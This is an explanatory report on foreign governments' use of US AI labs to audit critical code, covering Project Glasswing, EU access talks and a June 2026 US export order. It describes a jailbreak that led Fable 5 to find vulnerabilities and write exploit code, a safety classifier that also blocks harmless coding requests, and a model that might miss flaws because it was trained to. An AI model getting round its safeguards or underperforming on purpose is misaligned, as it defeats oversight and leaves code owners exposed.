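# Cross-border trust in AI labs that audit other countries' critical code

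## What an AI lab sees when it audits another country's code

In an AI code audit, an AI model searches software for security flaws by reading the code, testing the weak points it finds and reporting them, often with a proposed fix. The models that do this best come from a few American companies, above all Anthropic and OpenAI. Governments and infrastructure companies elsewhere want the same help for their critical code, meaning software whose failure would disrupt power, water, finance, health, communications or government. These audits usually give a company subject to US law at least part of that software and a record of its flaws.

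Source code is the text of a program, written in a language such as C or Python that a trained person can read. A vulnerability is a mistake in that text that lets an outsider make the program crash, leak data or run the outsider's commands. An exploit is a working method of using the vulnerability, often a short program or specially built message. A patch is a change to the code that removes the mistake, and it protects nobody until the people who run the software install it.

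Such mistakes can be very hard to see. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual skill at this work. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a 27-year-old flaw that the model found in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. When two computers exchange data, the receiver sends back messages listing which stretches have arrived. OpenBSD checked that the end of each stretch was plausible but did not check the start. The missing check was harmless by itself, but a start position about two billion places out of range made a later calculation overflow. One number then passed two tests that no number should pass together, and the system tried to write to a memory address that did not exist. Anyone able to send such a message could crash the machine.

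### The steps of an audit

Carlini's team put each program and its source code into a container, a walled-off environment on a computer, with no internet connection. Most of that code was public, so its owners gave up no secrecy, as owners of private code do. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how the company, a US internet infrastructure provider, ran Mythos Preview on more than fifty of its own repositories (the stores where developers keep code and its history). The title refers to Anthropic's programme for giving selected organisations its strongest cyber models to use on their own code.

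Anthropic also sells a hosted audit product, Claude Security, to business customers. It needs read access to the client's repositories, and according to Anthropic's *Use Claude Security*, the client can add context the code cannot show about how the software runs in practice, who can reach it and which risks the owner has accepted. The model uses this to write a threat model. OpenAI's competing product does the same, and its threat model covers attackers' entry points, trust boundaries, sensitive data and important code paths, according to OpenAI's *Codex Security*. The lab may therefore have a fairly good picture of the live system before the model finds any flaws.

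Next, Carlini and colleagues had the model score every file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain an interesting bug. A file of constants would get a 1, and a file that handles logins or raw data from the internet would get a 5. Separate copies of the model then took one file each, starting with the highest-scoring files. Their instructions were little more than a request to find a vulnerability.

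What leaves the owner's hands depends on where the audit runs, and product descriptions can mislead. Anthropic offers a plug-in version of its scanner that runs in the client's own session, and its product page, *Claude Security*, advertises this version as "keeping all code inside your environment". The repository does stay there, but the model runs elsewhere. Anthropic's *Data usage* states that all prompts (the text sent to the model) and all outputs cross the network, so any code the model reads must be sent too. The web version of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, copies the full repository to a machine that Anthropic manages.

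The model tests a suspect passage by running the program, adding debugging code and trying inputs until it either drops the idea or makes the program fail. This leaves logs and, if the test succeeds, a proof of concept, which is a small working attack. A fresh copy of the model then reads the bug report and judges whether the flaw is real and worth attention. The ratings seem fairly reliable. Human contractors, who therefore also saw the flaws, reviewed 198 of Mythos Preview's reports for Anthropic. They agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases and were within one level of it in 98%.

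The audit produces a list of the flaws it found. Each entry in Claude Security gives the file and line numbers, the severity, how an attacker would reach and exploit the flaw, and advice on repairing it. The list does not always have the same access restrictions as the code. When a project's owner leaves the client's organisation, the colleague who takes over can read the project's findings even for repositories they have no right to open.

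The last thing the lab sees is a draft patch. Anthropic and OpenAI both let a person on the client's side decide whether to apply it. Until that person applies it, the draft reveals the flaw about as clearly as the report does.

### Why the findings list can be worse to lose than the code

Stealing an audit's list of findings saves a thief the work of searching the source code for flaws, because the list describes the flaws and where they are. The thief keeps this advantage until the owner installs the patches.

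Hackers have stolen both source code and lists of unfixed flaws, sometimes in the same breach. In August 2025 F5, a Seattle company whose BIG-IP products manage traffic and security on corporate networks, discovered that state-backed hackers had gained long-term access to its systems. They took parts of the source code and details of vulnerabilities that F5 was still working on, and a senior US official warned of potentially "catastrophic" compromises, according to Bloomberg's *US Warns of ‘Catastrophic’ Hacks After Cyber Firm F5 Breach* (2025). An older case involved only a list of flaws. In Menn's *Microsoft's own bug tracking database was hacked in 2013* (2017), five former Microsoft employees said that a skilled hacking group had broken into the company's internal database of unfixed flaws, some of them critical, in Windows and other products. Microsoft had not told its customers about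 the breach.

Turning a listed vulnerability into an attack used to take a skilled person. Carlini and colleagues gave models a set of vulnerabilities, which Mozilla had already patched, from the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript. Anthropic's earlier model Opus 4.6 had produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that this ability to build complete attacks had concerned them most in internal testing, more than the model's skill at finding flaws.

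The same progress also makes stealing code more like stealing a list of findings. The thousand runs over OpenBSD that turned up the crash cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. Someone who steals private code and has a model that strong can presumably make their own list for a similar sum. Stolen code is slower to exploit than a stolen list, but the danger lasts longer, because each patch removes one finding from the list while the code stays useful to the thief for as long as the owner runs anything descended from it.

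Open-source code is already public, so secrecy matters only once an audit finds something. By 22 May 2026, Mythos Preview had found 23,019 candidate flaws in 281 open-source projects, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*. Outside security firms had reviewed 1,900 of them and confirmed 1,726, leaving 21,119 that nobody outside Anthropic had reviewed. The projects' maintainers had received 1,596 reports, and 97 fixes had been made. Many of the unreviewed flaws probably concern software that foreign governments use every day, although those governments never sent Anthropic any code.

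### Where the model runs, and who can see or stop it

The owner of critical code who hires an AI lab to audit it takes on three risks. Exposure risk is the chance that a government, a thief or the lab itself sees the code or the list of findings. Cut-off risk is the chance that the lab or its government withdraws access to the model. Conduct risk is the chance that the lab or its model does the audit carelessly, incompletely or harmfully. An incomplete audit is the ordinary form of conduct risk. Anthropic acknowledges that two scans of identical code by its own products can return different results, so a report with few findings is weak evidence that the code is sound.

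How much each risk matters depends largely on the delivery mode, meaning where the model runs during the audit. It can run on the lab's own service, a commercial cloud, a sovereign cloud, or the client's hardware. To compare these modes, suppose a European grid operator has spent twenty years writing its own software to open and close switches in its substations, and no outsider has ever read the code. An audit would find forty serious flaws. The operator can change substation software only during planned outages, so patching all the flaws would take nine months. During that time, the list of flaws would probably be the most sensitive document the company owns.

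With **the lab's own service**, the operator connects its repositories and the lab's machines run the audit. Claude Security works this way. Scans by a Mythos model come as standard only with this hosted product, not with the plug-in. The lab holds the code, the notes on how the grid fits together, the logs and the list of forty. For this product, Anthropic offers neither zero data retention (a contract term under which the provider does not store inputs and outputs after processing) nor encryption with keys that the client manages.

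Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says that by default no Anthropic employee can read the prompts and outputs the company retains from its strongest models. Approved reviewers can read them when an automated system flags something as potentially harmful, and an audit that writes working attacks on a power grid could plausibly be flagged. An intruder in the lab's network might also read the material, as might US agencies using powers such as Section 702 and the CLOUD Act, the main American laws on foreign surveillance and on demands for data held by US companies.

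The lab or the US government could also stop the audit at short notice, and the operator might lose its findings along with the model. A milder case occurred in November 2026, when Anthropic retired the earlier version of Claude Security. It moved most projects to the new version, but clients could no longer open the others or export findings from them. Anthropic's terms also let clients scan only code that they own, so the audit would miss any modules that the operator licenses from equipment makers.

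On a commercial cloud, the model runs in the data centres of a company that rents out computing, such as Amazon or Google. The operator could run the plug-in on its own computers and send the prompts to Amazon. The report and draft patches would then be saved in a folder on the operator's machine, as Anthropic's *Scan your codebase for vulnerabilities* explains, but Amazon's systems would still process every passage the model read and every finding it wrote. For Mythos-class models, Anthropic has required since 9 June 2026 that prompts and outputs be kept for 30 days on every platform, with exceptions for some customers. On Amazon's and Google's clouds, the cloud company keeps these records. Microsoft's Foundry service instead routes requests to Anthropic's infrastructure, so choosing Microsoft would not keep an operator's code away from the lab.

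In this mode, the lab sees little of the code. Another American company, subject to the same laws, sees it instead and can also cut off the client's access. The audit might also be weaker, because the plug-in uses whatever models the client's account includes, and Fable, the version of Mythos that Anthropic sells more widely, has extra cybersecurity safeguards.

A **sovereign cloud** is a cloud service set up so that foreign governments and owners have limited or no control over it. A European company might own the building, employ the staff and hold the encryption keys. In the best case, no American company could hand over the list of forty to a US agency that wanted it. That protection fails if the supplier of the underlying software keeps a way in for maintenance. The risk of being cut off is smaller but remains, since an installed model might keep working after a political quarrel while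 newer versions stopped arriving. The lab must also agree to put its most valuable property, the trained model, on machines it does not control, and the operator can't force it to.

**The client's hardware.** The operator runs the model on its own servers, with no outside connection if it prefers. Anthropic and OpenAI do not hand out their strongest models, so in practice the operator uses an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download. Nobody outside the company sees the code or the findings, and nobody can recall a copy of the model already on the disk. This setup does not remove conduct risk. The operator's engineers must build the container, weed out false alarms and decide how far to trust a result that reports no flaws, all without a lab's help. Disconnecting the server stops the model from leaking secrets, but the model may still miss flaws because it is weak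 or because someone trained it to.

The US government audits its own code without any of this crossing a border. Its civilian cyber defence agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), had no access to Mythos Preview in April 2026, although some other agencies did, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). CISA got full access in about the second week of June, still without clear guidance from the White House, according to DiMolfetta's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026). On 6 July, three unnamed sources told Reuters that a CISA team was scanning government repositories with Mythos, and two of them said it had already found a large number of vulnerabilities (Satter, *Exclusive-US cyber agency is using Anthropic's Mythos to audit government code*). Satter could not establish how much code the team had covered or how serious the bugs were.

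Like the grid operator, CISA has to worry about thieves and a careless audit, but it need not worry that the lab is subject to a foreign court. CISA's access was less secure than one might expect for a domestic agency. It had to wait in the spring, and the Pentagon, in a dispute with Anthropic, labelled the company a supply-chain risk until a judge blocked the label in March. But the White House's demand that Anthropic stop foreigners from running Fable, which led to a worldwide shutdown of the model, was aimed at users like the grid operator.

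## Project Glasswing and the foreign governments that asked to join

Many of the foreigners whom Washington cut off in June 2026 had only just gained access to Anthropic's strongest models, or were still asking for it. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, it declined to sell the model to the public because attackers could also use it to find software flaws. Instead, it set up Project Glasswing, a form of structured access, in which a lab releases a model only to vetted users on set conditions. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), many other companies would probably have equally strong models within six to twelve months, and the owners of important software needed to fix their flaws before then.

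The eleven partners Anthropic named at the launch were all American. They were the cloud companies Amazon, Google and Microsoft, the chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, and Apple, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations also got access, and most of the first fifty or so were US companies, according to The Manila Times' *Anthropic expands access to powerful Mythos AI model* (2026).

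Britain was the main exception. Its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, tried Mythos Preview on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attacker has to carry out a long chain of steps. Anthropic reported in May that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both.

### The terms of membership

Anthropic chose the members. In early June it was still working on a formal procedure for doing so, and organisations had spent two months lobbying it behind the scenes, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). On 2 June Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, including many in the power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware sectors. It chose them based on how much damage an attack on their code could do, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could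 affect more than 100 million people.

That test suits companies whose products are used worldwide. No EU member state has 100 million inhabitants, so a national power grid or tax system would usually not meet it on its own. Many of the new members were vendors whose code governments around the world rely on. A government that uses their software gets some of the benefit through patches, without showing Anthropic anything.

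Each new member also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, which the company did not list in its announcement. In August, the company was still adding organisations that protected critical infrastructure and met what SecurityWeek called "strict security control requirements".

Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to cover members' initial use. After that, members would pay $25 for every million tokens the model reads and $125 for every million it writes. A token is a fragment of text, often shorter than a word. At roughly ten tokens per line, reading a million lines of code once would cost about $250. An audit would cost much more, because the model reads the important parts many times and writes a good deal, but the bill would still be small for a government.

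Members could access the model through Anthropic's own service or through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud, but not through a sovereign cloud or on their own hardware. They kept their repositories, and the model received whatever passages it needed to read.

The rules for sharing findings depended on whose code it was. Members scanned their own systems and could share what they learned with one another "to the extent they're able". Anthropic promised to publish a report within 90 days, covering only what it could safely disclose. For open-source software, Anthropic or one of six outside security firms reproduced a flaw before reporting it to the project's maintainers. Anthropic followed the industry custom of publishing details 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if one was released before then.

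At the launch Anthropic also published cryptographic hashes of its descriptions of many unpatched flaws. A hash is a short string computed from a text. Nobody can recover the text from the string, but when Anthropic publishes the text, anyone can recompute the string and confirm that the company had the finding in April.

None of this gave a foreign government a right to see anything early. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic is finally giving the EU access to Mythos* (2026), European officials learned that Mythos had found flaws in software their banks and ministries used every day, but no European institution could see the findings.

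The US government was involved in the programme from the start, and its role grew. In April Anthropic was discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with US officials, and in June it expanded the programme after several weeks of work with them and others. The Korean news article *앤트로픽, AI 보안검증 확대⋯전력망·금융망까지* (정, 2026) reports that Anthropic began vetting new applicants together with the US government when it reorganised the programme in October. A foreign operator that wants to join now has to satisfy the US government as well as Anthropic.

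### The EU's five months

Euro-area finance ministers, the European Central Bank and several member states demanded access to Mythos that spring. ENISA, the European Union Agency for Cybersecurity, would eventually get it. Anthropic and the European Commission, the EU's executive, met four or five times without result. In early May Anthropic declined to discuss the model's risks with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice.

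According to LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, Politico reported on 11 May that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to a new model that could find and exploit vulnerabilities. George Osborne, a former British finance minister leading the talks for OpenAI, said the company had also started contacting member states to help defend Europe's institutions, utilities and other important infrastructure. OpenAI already had a comparable scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, which vets security researchers and organisations before giving them models for defensive work. The Commission was also pressing Anthropic. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that once the EU's AI Office, which supervises advanced models, gained its enforcement powers in August, the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos if needed.

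Commission officials then flew to San Francisco and met Anthropic on 29 May. Over the following weekend the company told the Commission that ENISA could join Project Glasswing, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). The conditions of the offer were still to be settled. One open question was how much access Anthropic itself would have to EU systems when European bodies used the model, according to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*, which cited the Financial Times. The EU also needed a framework that would guarantee secure access, a person close to the talks told Pisonero Hernández in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*.

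On 12 June, before the two sides had agreed, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, Mythos 5 (the successor to Mythos Preview) and Fable 5.

Reports disagree about whether ENISA lost access that day. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) counted ENISA among the members that the order cut off. Bertuzzi (2026), in *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models*, wrote on 7 July that ENISA had gained restricted access to Mythos. Both probably mistook an offer of access for access. In June an ENISA official said that the agency had no active access, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*, and The Next Web's own article says Anthropic and ENISA were still in talks days before the order.

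Regnier confirmed on 10 September 2026 that ENISA had access to Mythos 5 and was testing it. Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic had promised this access three months earlier and had only just provided it. ENISA's access therefore most likely began shortly before 10 September, about five months after the launch and ten weeks after Washington lifted its order.

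Under the known terms, ENISA may use the model only for defence. It got Mythos 5 but not Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had released on 1 September. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that the two sides had argued for months over the nature and scope of the access. Anthropic declined to comment on the result, so outsiders cannot tell what they agreed about Anthropic's reach into EU systems. ENISA got access after customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan, who could run Mythos 5 scans of their own code through Claude Security from August, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*.

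OpenAI started later than Anthropic but gave ENISA access to its models sooner. Before ENISA received Mythos 5, OpenAI had already given it GPT-5.6-Cyber and then GPT-6 Astra, the company's latest model at the time, according to Newman (2026) in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*. ENISA can now compare two labs' models, and it would still have one if the other lab withdrew. This only partly protects it from being cut off, because both companies answer to the same government.

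ENISA's position since then is less clear. On 6 October Anthropic merged Project Glasswing into a wider scheme with three tiers (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). The lowest tier covers defensive work such as analysing vulnerabilities, and the middle one adds simulated attacks. The highest, Specialized Access, is for the few organisations that test the safeguards of systems like power grids, air traffic, interbank payments and government networks. Existing Glasswing members move to the highest tier automatically, and every tier includes Mythos 5.1 and later models. If Anthropic treats ENISA as an ordinary member, the agency should by now have Mythos 5.1 and its successor 5.2, but the Commission's September confirmation covered only Mythos 5.

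### What the members found, and what remains unfixed

After about a month, Anthropic and its first fifty or so partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. These included 400 of the 2,000 bugs Cloudflare found in its most important systems. Cloudflare's team thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers do. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one release of Firefox, more than ten times as many as Anthropic's previous model had helped it find two releases earlier. According to 정, the programme had found more than 129,000 vulnerabilities by the end of July, 33,000 of them high-risk.

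These totals need some discounting. Anthropic published a check on its open-source findings, in which the model had rated 6,202 flaws as high or critical. By 22 May, reviewers, nearly all from outside security firms, had assessed 1,752 of them. They judged 90.6% to be real, but only 62.4% to be high or critical. That is much harsher than the contractors' verdict on the model's ratings in April. Anthropic did not specify whether people had checked the partners' 10,000 flaws. If those were the model's own ratings, the same discount would leave about 6,000, still a very large number for a month's work.

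Repair has gone much more slowly. By late May maintainers had patched only about 6% of the open-source flaws reported to them. They had patched a larger share of the high and critical severity flaws, 75 of 530, but Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws of that severity. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, quoted figures showing that 88 of the 97 patched flaws had a public identifier or advisory, which is how a foreign operator would normally learn that its software needs updating.

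Some of the gap arises because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, so Anthropic counts the fix only if it notices the patch itself. But Anthropic also admitted in May that it was adding work to an overloaded system. A serious bug took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers had asked the company to report more slowly. VulnCheck, a security firm that examined Anthropic's public ledger of findings, also doubts the quality of some reports. One set included three false positives and a bug that was not a security flaw, all of which a volunteer has to read to find the one confirmed vulnerability.

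On 8 October, Anthropic (2026) conceded that Project Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough and announced a programme that sends engineers to work on site with the defenders of power, water and transport systems. This may help with patching, but operators outside the US would have to let in an American company's staff as well as its model.

Slow repairs make membership less valuable to a foreign government, because every flaw it cannot fix quickly stays on a list of findings that it has to protect.

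### Asking for the model without showing code

European governments tried to join, and the refusals came from the American side. Anthropic held back for weeks. Downing Street asked the White House to exempt Britain from the June order, and the answer was "zero chance".

These requests don't really show that foreign governments are unconcerned about exposure risk, because almost none of them involved handing over code. The British institute attacked simulated networks. ENISA advises and coordinates but does not run any country's grid, and according to the Commission it has so far only tested Mythos 5. The finance ministers and the central bank were worried about flaws that Anthropic had already found in other people's software. A government can be eager for this kind of help and still be unwilling to let a US company read its tax system's code.

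The members that did show code were mostly companies. 9to5Mac (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that they include Samsung of South Korea, which joined in the June expansion along with NATO. Samsung's decision is weak evidence of what the South Korean government would do with its own systems, since a private company can weigh the commercial gain against the risk without considering military secrets. Swiss authorities were in an even weaker position. In May they were assessing the danger from Mythos while access remained restricted, according to OECD's *EU and Swiss Authorities Assess Cybersecurity Risks of Anthropic's Mythos AI Model*.

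European bodies bargained over how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems, the one point where they might have had to expose something. This dispute is the clearest sign of concern about exposure in the negotiation. It caused or contributed to a delay but did not stop the deal.

The French bank BNP Paribas came closer to choosing another supplier when it expanded its partnership with Mistral, a French AI company, to prepare for powerful cyber models. European banks had no access to Mythos at the time, so this looks more like a precaution against being left out than a refusal to share code.

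There is also a selection effect. A government that doesn't want an American lab to read its critical code can simply not apply, and it has good reason to keep quiet about why. The public record of Project Glasswing is therefore little help in estimating how many such governments there are.

### Did Europe shut itself out?

Ieva Ilves, who advises Ukraine's digital ministry and the Finnish security company WithSecure, argued in an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) that Europe had caused its own exclusion. No EU institution had access at the time.

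Her first point is that Anthropic may have avoided obligations under the EU's AI Act by keeping Mythos in a closed preview. A developer's duties under the Act begin when it places a model on the European market. A model that can hack on its own would count as a systemic risk, and its developer would owe the EU technical documentation, risk assessments and adversarial tests, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Her second point is that Europe has legal authority but no body that labs and security agencies trust to test such a model. Britain has one, and signed an agreement with the US in 2024 to share testing methods and exchange staff. A third problem, which underlies the other two, is that Washington no longer fully trusts its European allies. The lab can then cite European regulation as its reason for restricting access while Washington cites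 national security, and Europe is excluded for both reasons.

The legal point is the weakest of these. OpenAI faces the same Act and the same fines, and it offered Europe a cyber model in May. Switzerland is not in the EU, yet its authorities also had to assess Mythos from outside. Anthropic had signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models and sold its other models there, so it was not avoiding European law in general. The offer to ENISA also came two months before the Commission's enforcement powers began, so the EU had not softened anything in exchange.

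Ilves could answer that the law still affected whom the labs preferred to deal with. Bertuzzi reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had favoured the British institute for testing because it has no regulatory power. ENISA is an agency of the EU, which can fine the labs. It is hard to know how much this mattered to Anthropic, but it fits the months of argument over scope.

It is also unclear how much the Commission's new powers helped. From 2 August it could demand access to models for evaluation, and BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) tied ENISA's access to Article 55 of the Act. That article sets out developers' obligations, but the Commission's power to examine a model comes from Article 92. Regnier credited "constructive engagement" with Anthropic rather than a legal demand. The approaching deadline may have made Anthropic more willing to cooperate,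 but the timing fits equally well with Washington lifting its order at the end of June.

Ilves's criticism about the missing testing body is better supported. The British institute had access to Mythos in the spring, while ENISA was offered access in May but still needed a framework for secure access before it could use the model. The Commission is now building a secure testing platform, due by the end of 2026, which suggests it accepts this part of the criticism.

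Her claim about distrust is harder to judge. The June order covered every foreign national, including Anthropic's own staff, so it is hard to read as a verdict on Europe. Christakis (2026), a law professor at the University of Grenoble Alpes, argued that it reflected either a legitimate security worry or an overreaction, and was not a deliberate "kill switch" against allies. Britain's experience also suggests that distrust was not the reason. Britain got early access to Mythos through its trusted institute and its agreement with Washington, but it was not exempted from the June order. According to an insider quoted by Techzine, the institute did not get Mythos 5.1 in September either.

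## The June 2026 US order that cut off foreign users

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026 and switched both off for every customer that Friday. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Project Glasswing members received it.

The order that ended this arrived at 5:21 pm Washington time on 12 June, in a letter from US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic now needed a government licence to supply either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story. He threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

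Under US export rules, a foreign person is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, or any organisation incorporated abroad. The order therefore applied to a Canadian engineer working in Texas as well as to a ministry in Paris. It also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, presumably including some whose help the company needed to fix the problem.

Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply with the order, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane. It could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone, including Americans. Its older models, such as Opus 4.8, kept running.

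### The technique that alarmed Washington

The order followed a report from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

An administration official told Axios that the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that officials had asked the company to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that it refused. He described the jailbreak as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon", according to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). Lutnick said he feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would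 use the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 before its launch and had approved the release. Both accounts could be true if officials approved the model and then changed their minds when they saw Amazon's findings.

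Anthropic's main reply was that Amazon had not shown anything special. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. That is most of what an AI code audit consists of. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested, down to the small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. If that is right, Chinese intelligence services already had a domestic tool that could do everything Amazon had demonstrated.

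Anthropic was judging its own product, weeks after filing to go public, so its tests need outside support, and they have a little. According to heise's *Anthropic's AI Mythos*, a security researcher who said she had seen Amazon's report thought that it did not describe a jailbreak and that the order was disproportionate. The New York Times reported that some of the officials involved later considered the report misleading, because GPT-5.5 could do the same things.

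The government's better argument is about future jailbreaks. Only Fable 5's safeguards keep the general public from using a model with Mythos 5's abilities, and Anthropic thinks someone will probably find a universal jailbreak eventually, a method that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. Comparing models on Amazon's examples can't show how close anyone was to finding one. Still, it is hard to see why this worry called for a ban within hours, or one aimed at a single company. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities.

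Some observers suspected that the order came from a grudge against Anthropic. Earlier in the year the company had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and in February the Pentagon responded by labelling it a supply-chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop the company. A week later, however, President Trump said Anthropic had "behaved very responsibly", according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn’t See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026). The feud probably made each side quicker to distrust the other, but there isn't good evidence that it caused the order. Foreign clients have reason to care either way, since their access may depend partly on their supplier's relationship with whichever administration is in power.

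Anthropic fixed the problem with an improved classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks the ones that look dangerous. It stops Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8. When Fable 5 returned in July, it was therefore probably somewhat worse at helping operators find flaws in their own code than before it became unavailable.

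### How a prompt came to count as an export

Export controls are rules on what US companies may send abroad without a licence. They cover goods, software and "technology", which here means information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers them.

The rules also apply inside the United States. If an American firm shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign person on US soil, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Under this rule, Lutnick's order could cover foreigners who used Fable 5 inside the United States.

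Lutnick cited two legal powers. The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. The second, in the export regulations, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries.

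He used them through an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it now needs a licence. BIS can issue these letters without public consultation. Commerce has sent them fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). Unlike those letters, which concerned particular buyers, this one covered every foreigner in the world.

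The main legal doubt is whether using a model over the internet is an export at all. A user of Fable 5 sends text and gets text back, while the model's weights (its trained parameters) stay on the company's servers. BIS said in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have that power.

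Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers how Commerce might reply. Commerce's most likely argument is that access to the model amounts to a slow transfer of the technology inside it, because of distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese labs of doing this. But in a similar case, the deemed-export rule exempts object code, the machine-readable form in which companies ship programs, even though a skilled person can laboriously reconstruct source code from it.

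Rozenshtein suggests another possible justification. A reply with the information needed to build a controlled hacking tool might itself be controlled technology. That would justify blocking such replies, but it would justify banning all foreign use only if the company's filters can't be trusted to catch them. The two sides disagreed about whether the filters could be trusted.

On balance, the order's legal basis looks weak. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order cancelled, arguing partly that Commerce had exceeded its powers. The government withdrew the order a week later. Even a very good legal case would have helped foreign users little in the meantime, because Anthropic obeyed on the first evening and few courts rule in less than the 18 days that the controls lasted.

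Christakis (2026), in *The Anthropic episode*, argues that the order targeted foreigners because officials wanted the models withdrawn for everyone but had no law that clearly allowed it. Export control was the strongest tool available, and it only restricts foreigners. The US government used it similarly in the 1990s, when it restricted exports of strong encryption that Americans could use freely at home. Christakis still considers nationality a poor test of danger, since the order covered a French engineer defending a hospital but not an American criminal.

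Much of the basis for the decision stayed private. The government did not publish the order, which became public only when Bloomberg printed it on 16 June. Amazon did not release its report, and Anthropic said on 12 June that officials had given it only verbal evidence. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress in July that other departments had not reviewed the letter and had not needed to. He said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk and not on a phone call, but would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House.

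### Who got access back, and when

Lutnick relaxed the order on 26 June, allowing Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 without a licence to the organisations listed in an annex to his letter and to their foreign employees. Anthropic's own foreign staff could also use the model again, but Fable 5 remained unavailable to everyone. Lutnick could change the list at any time, according to the terms quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026) put the number of approved companies and institutions at more than 100. All of them were American, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). A French citizen employed by one of these companies could therefore use Mythos 5, but the French government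 could not.

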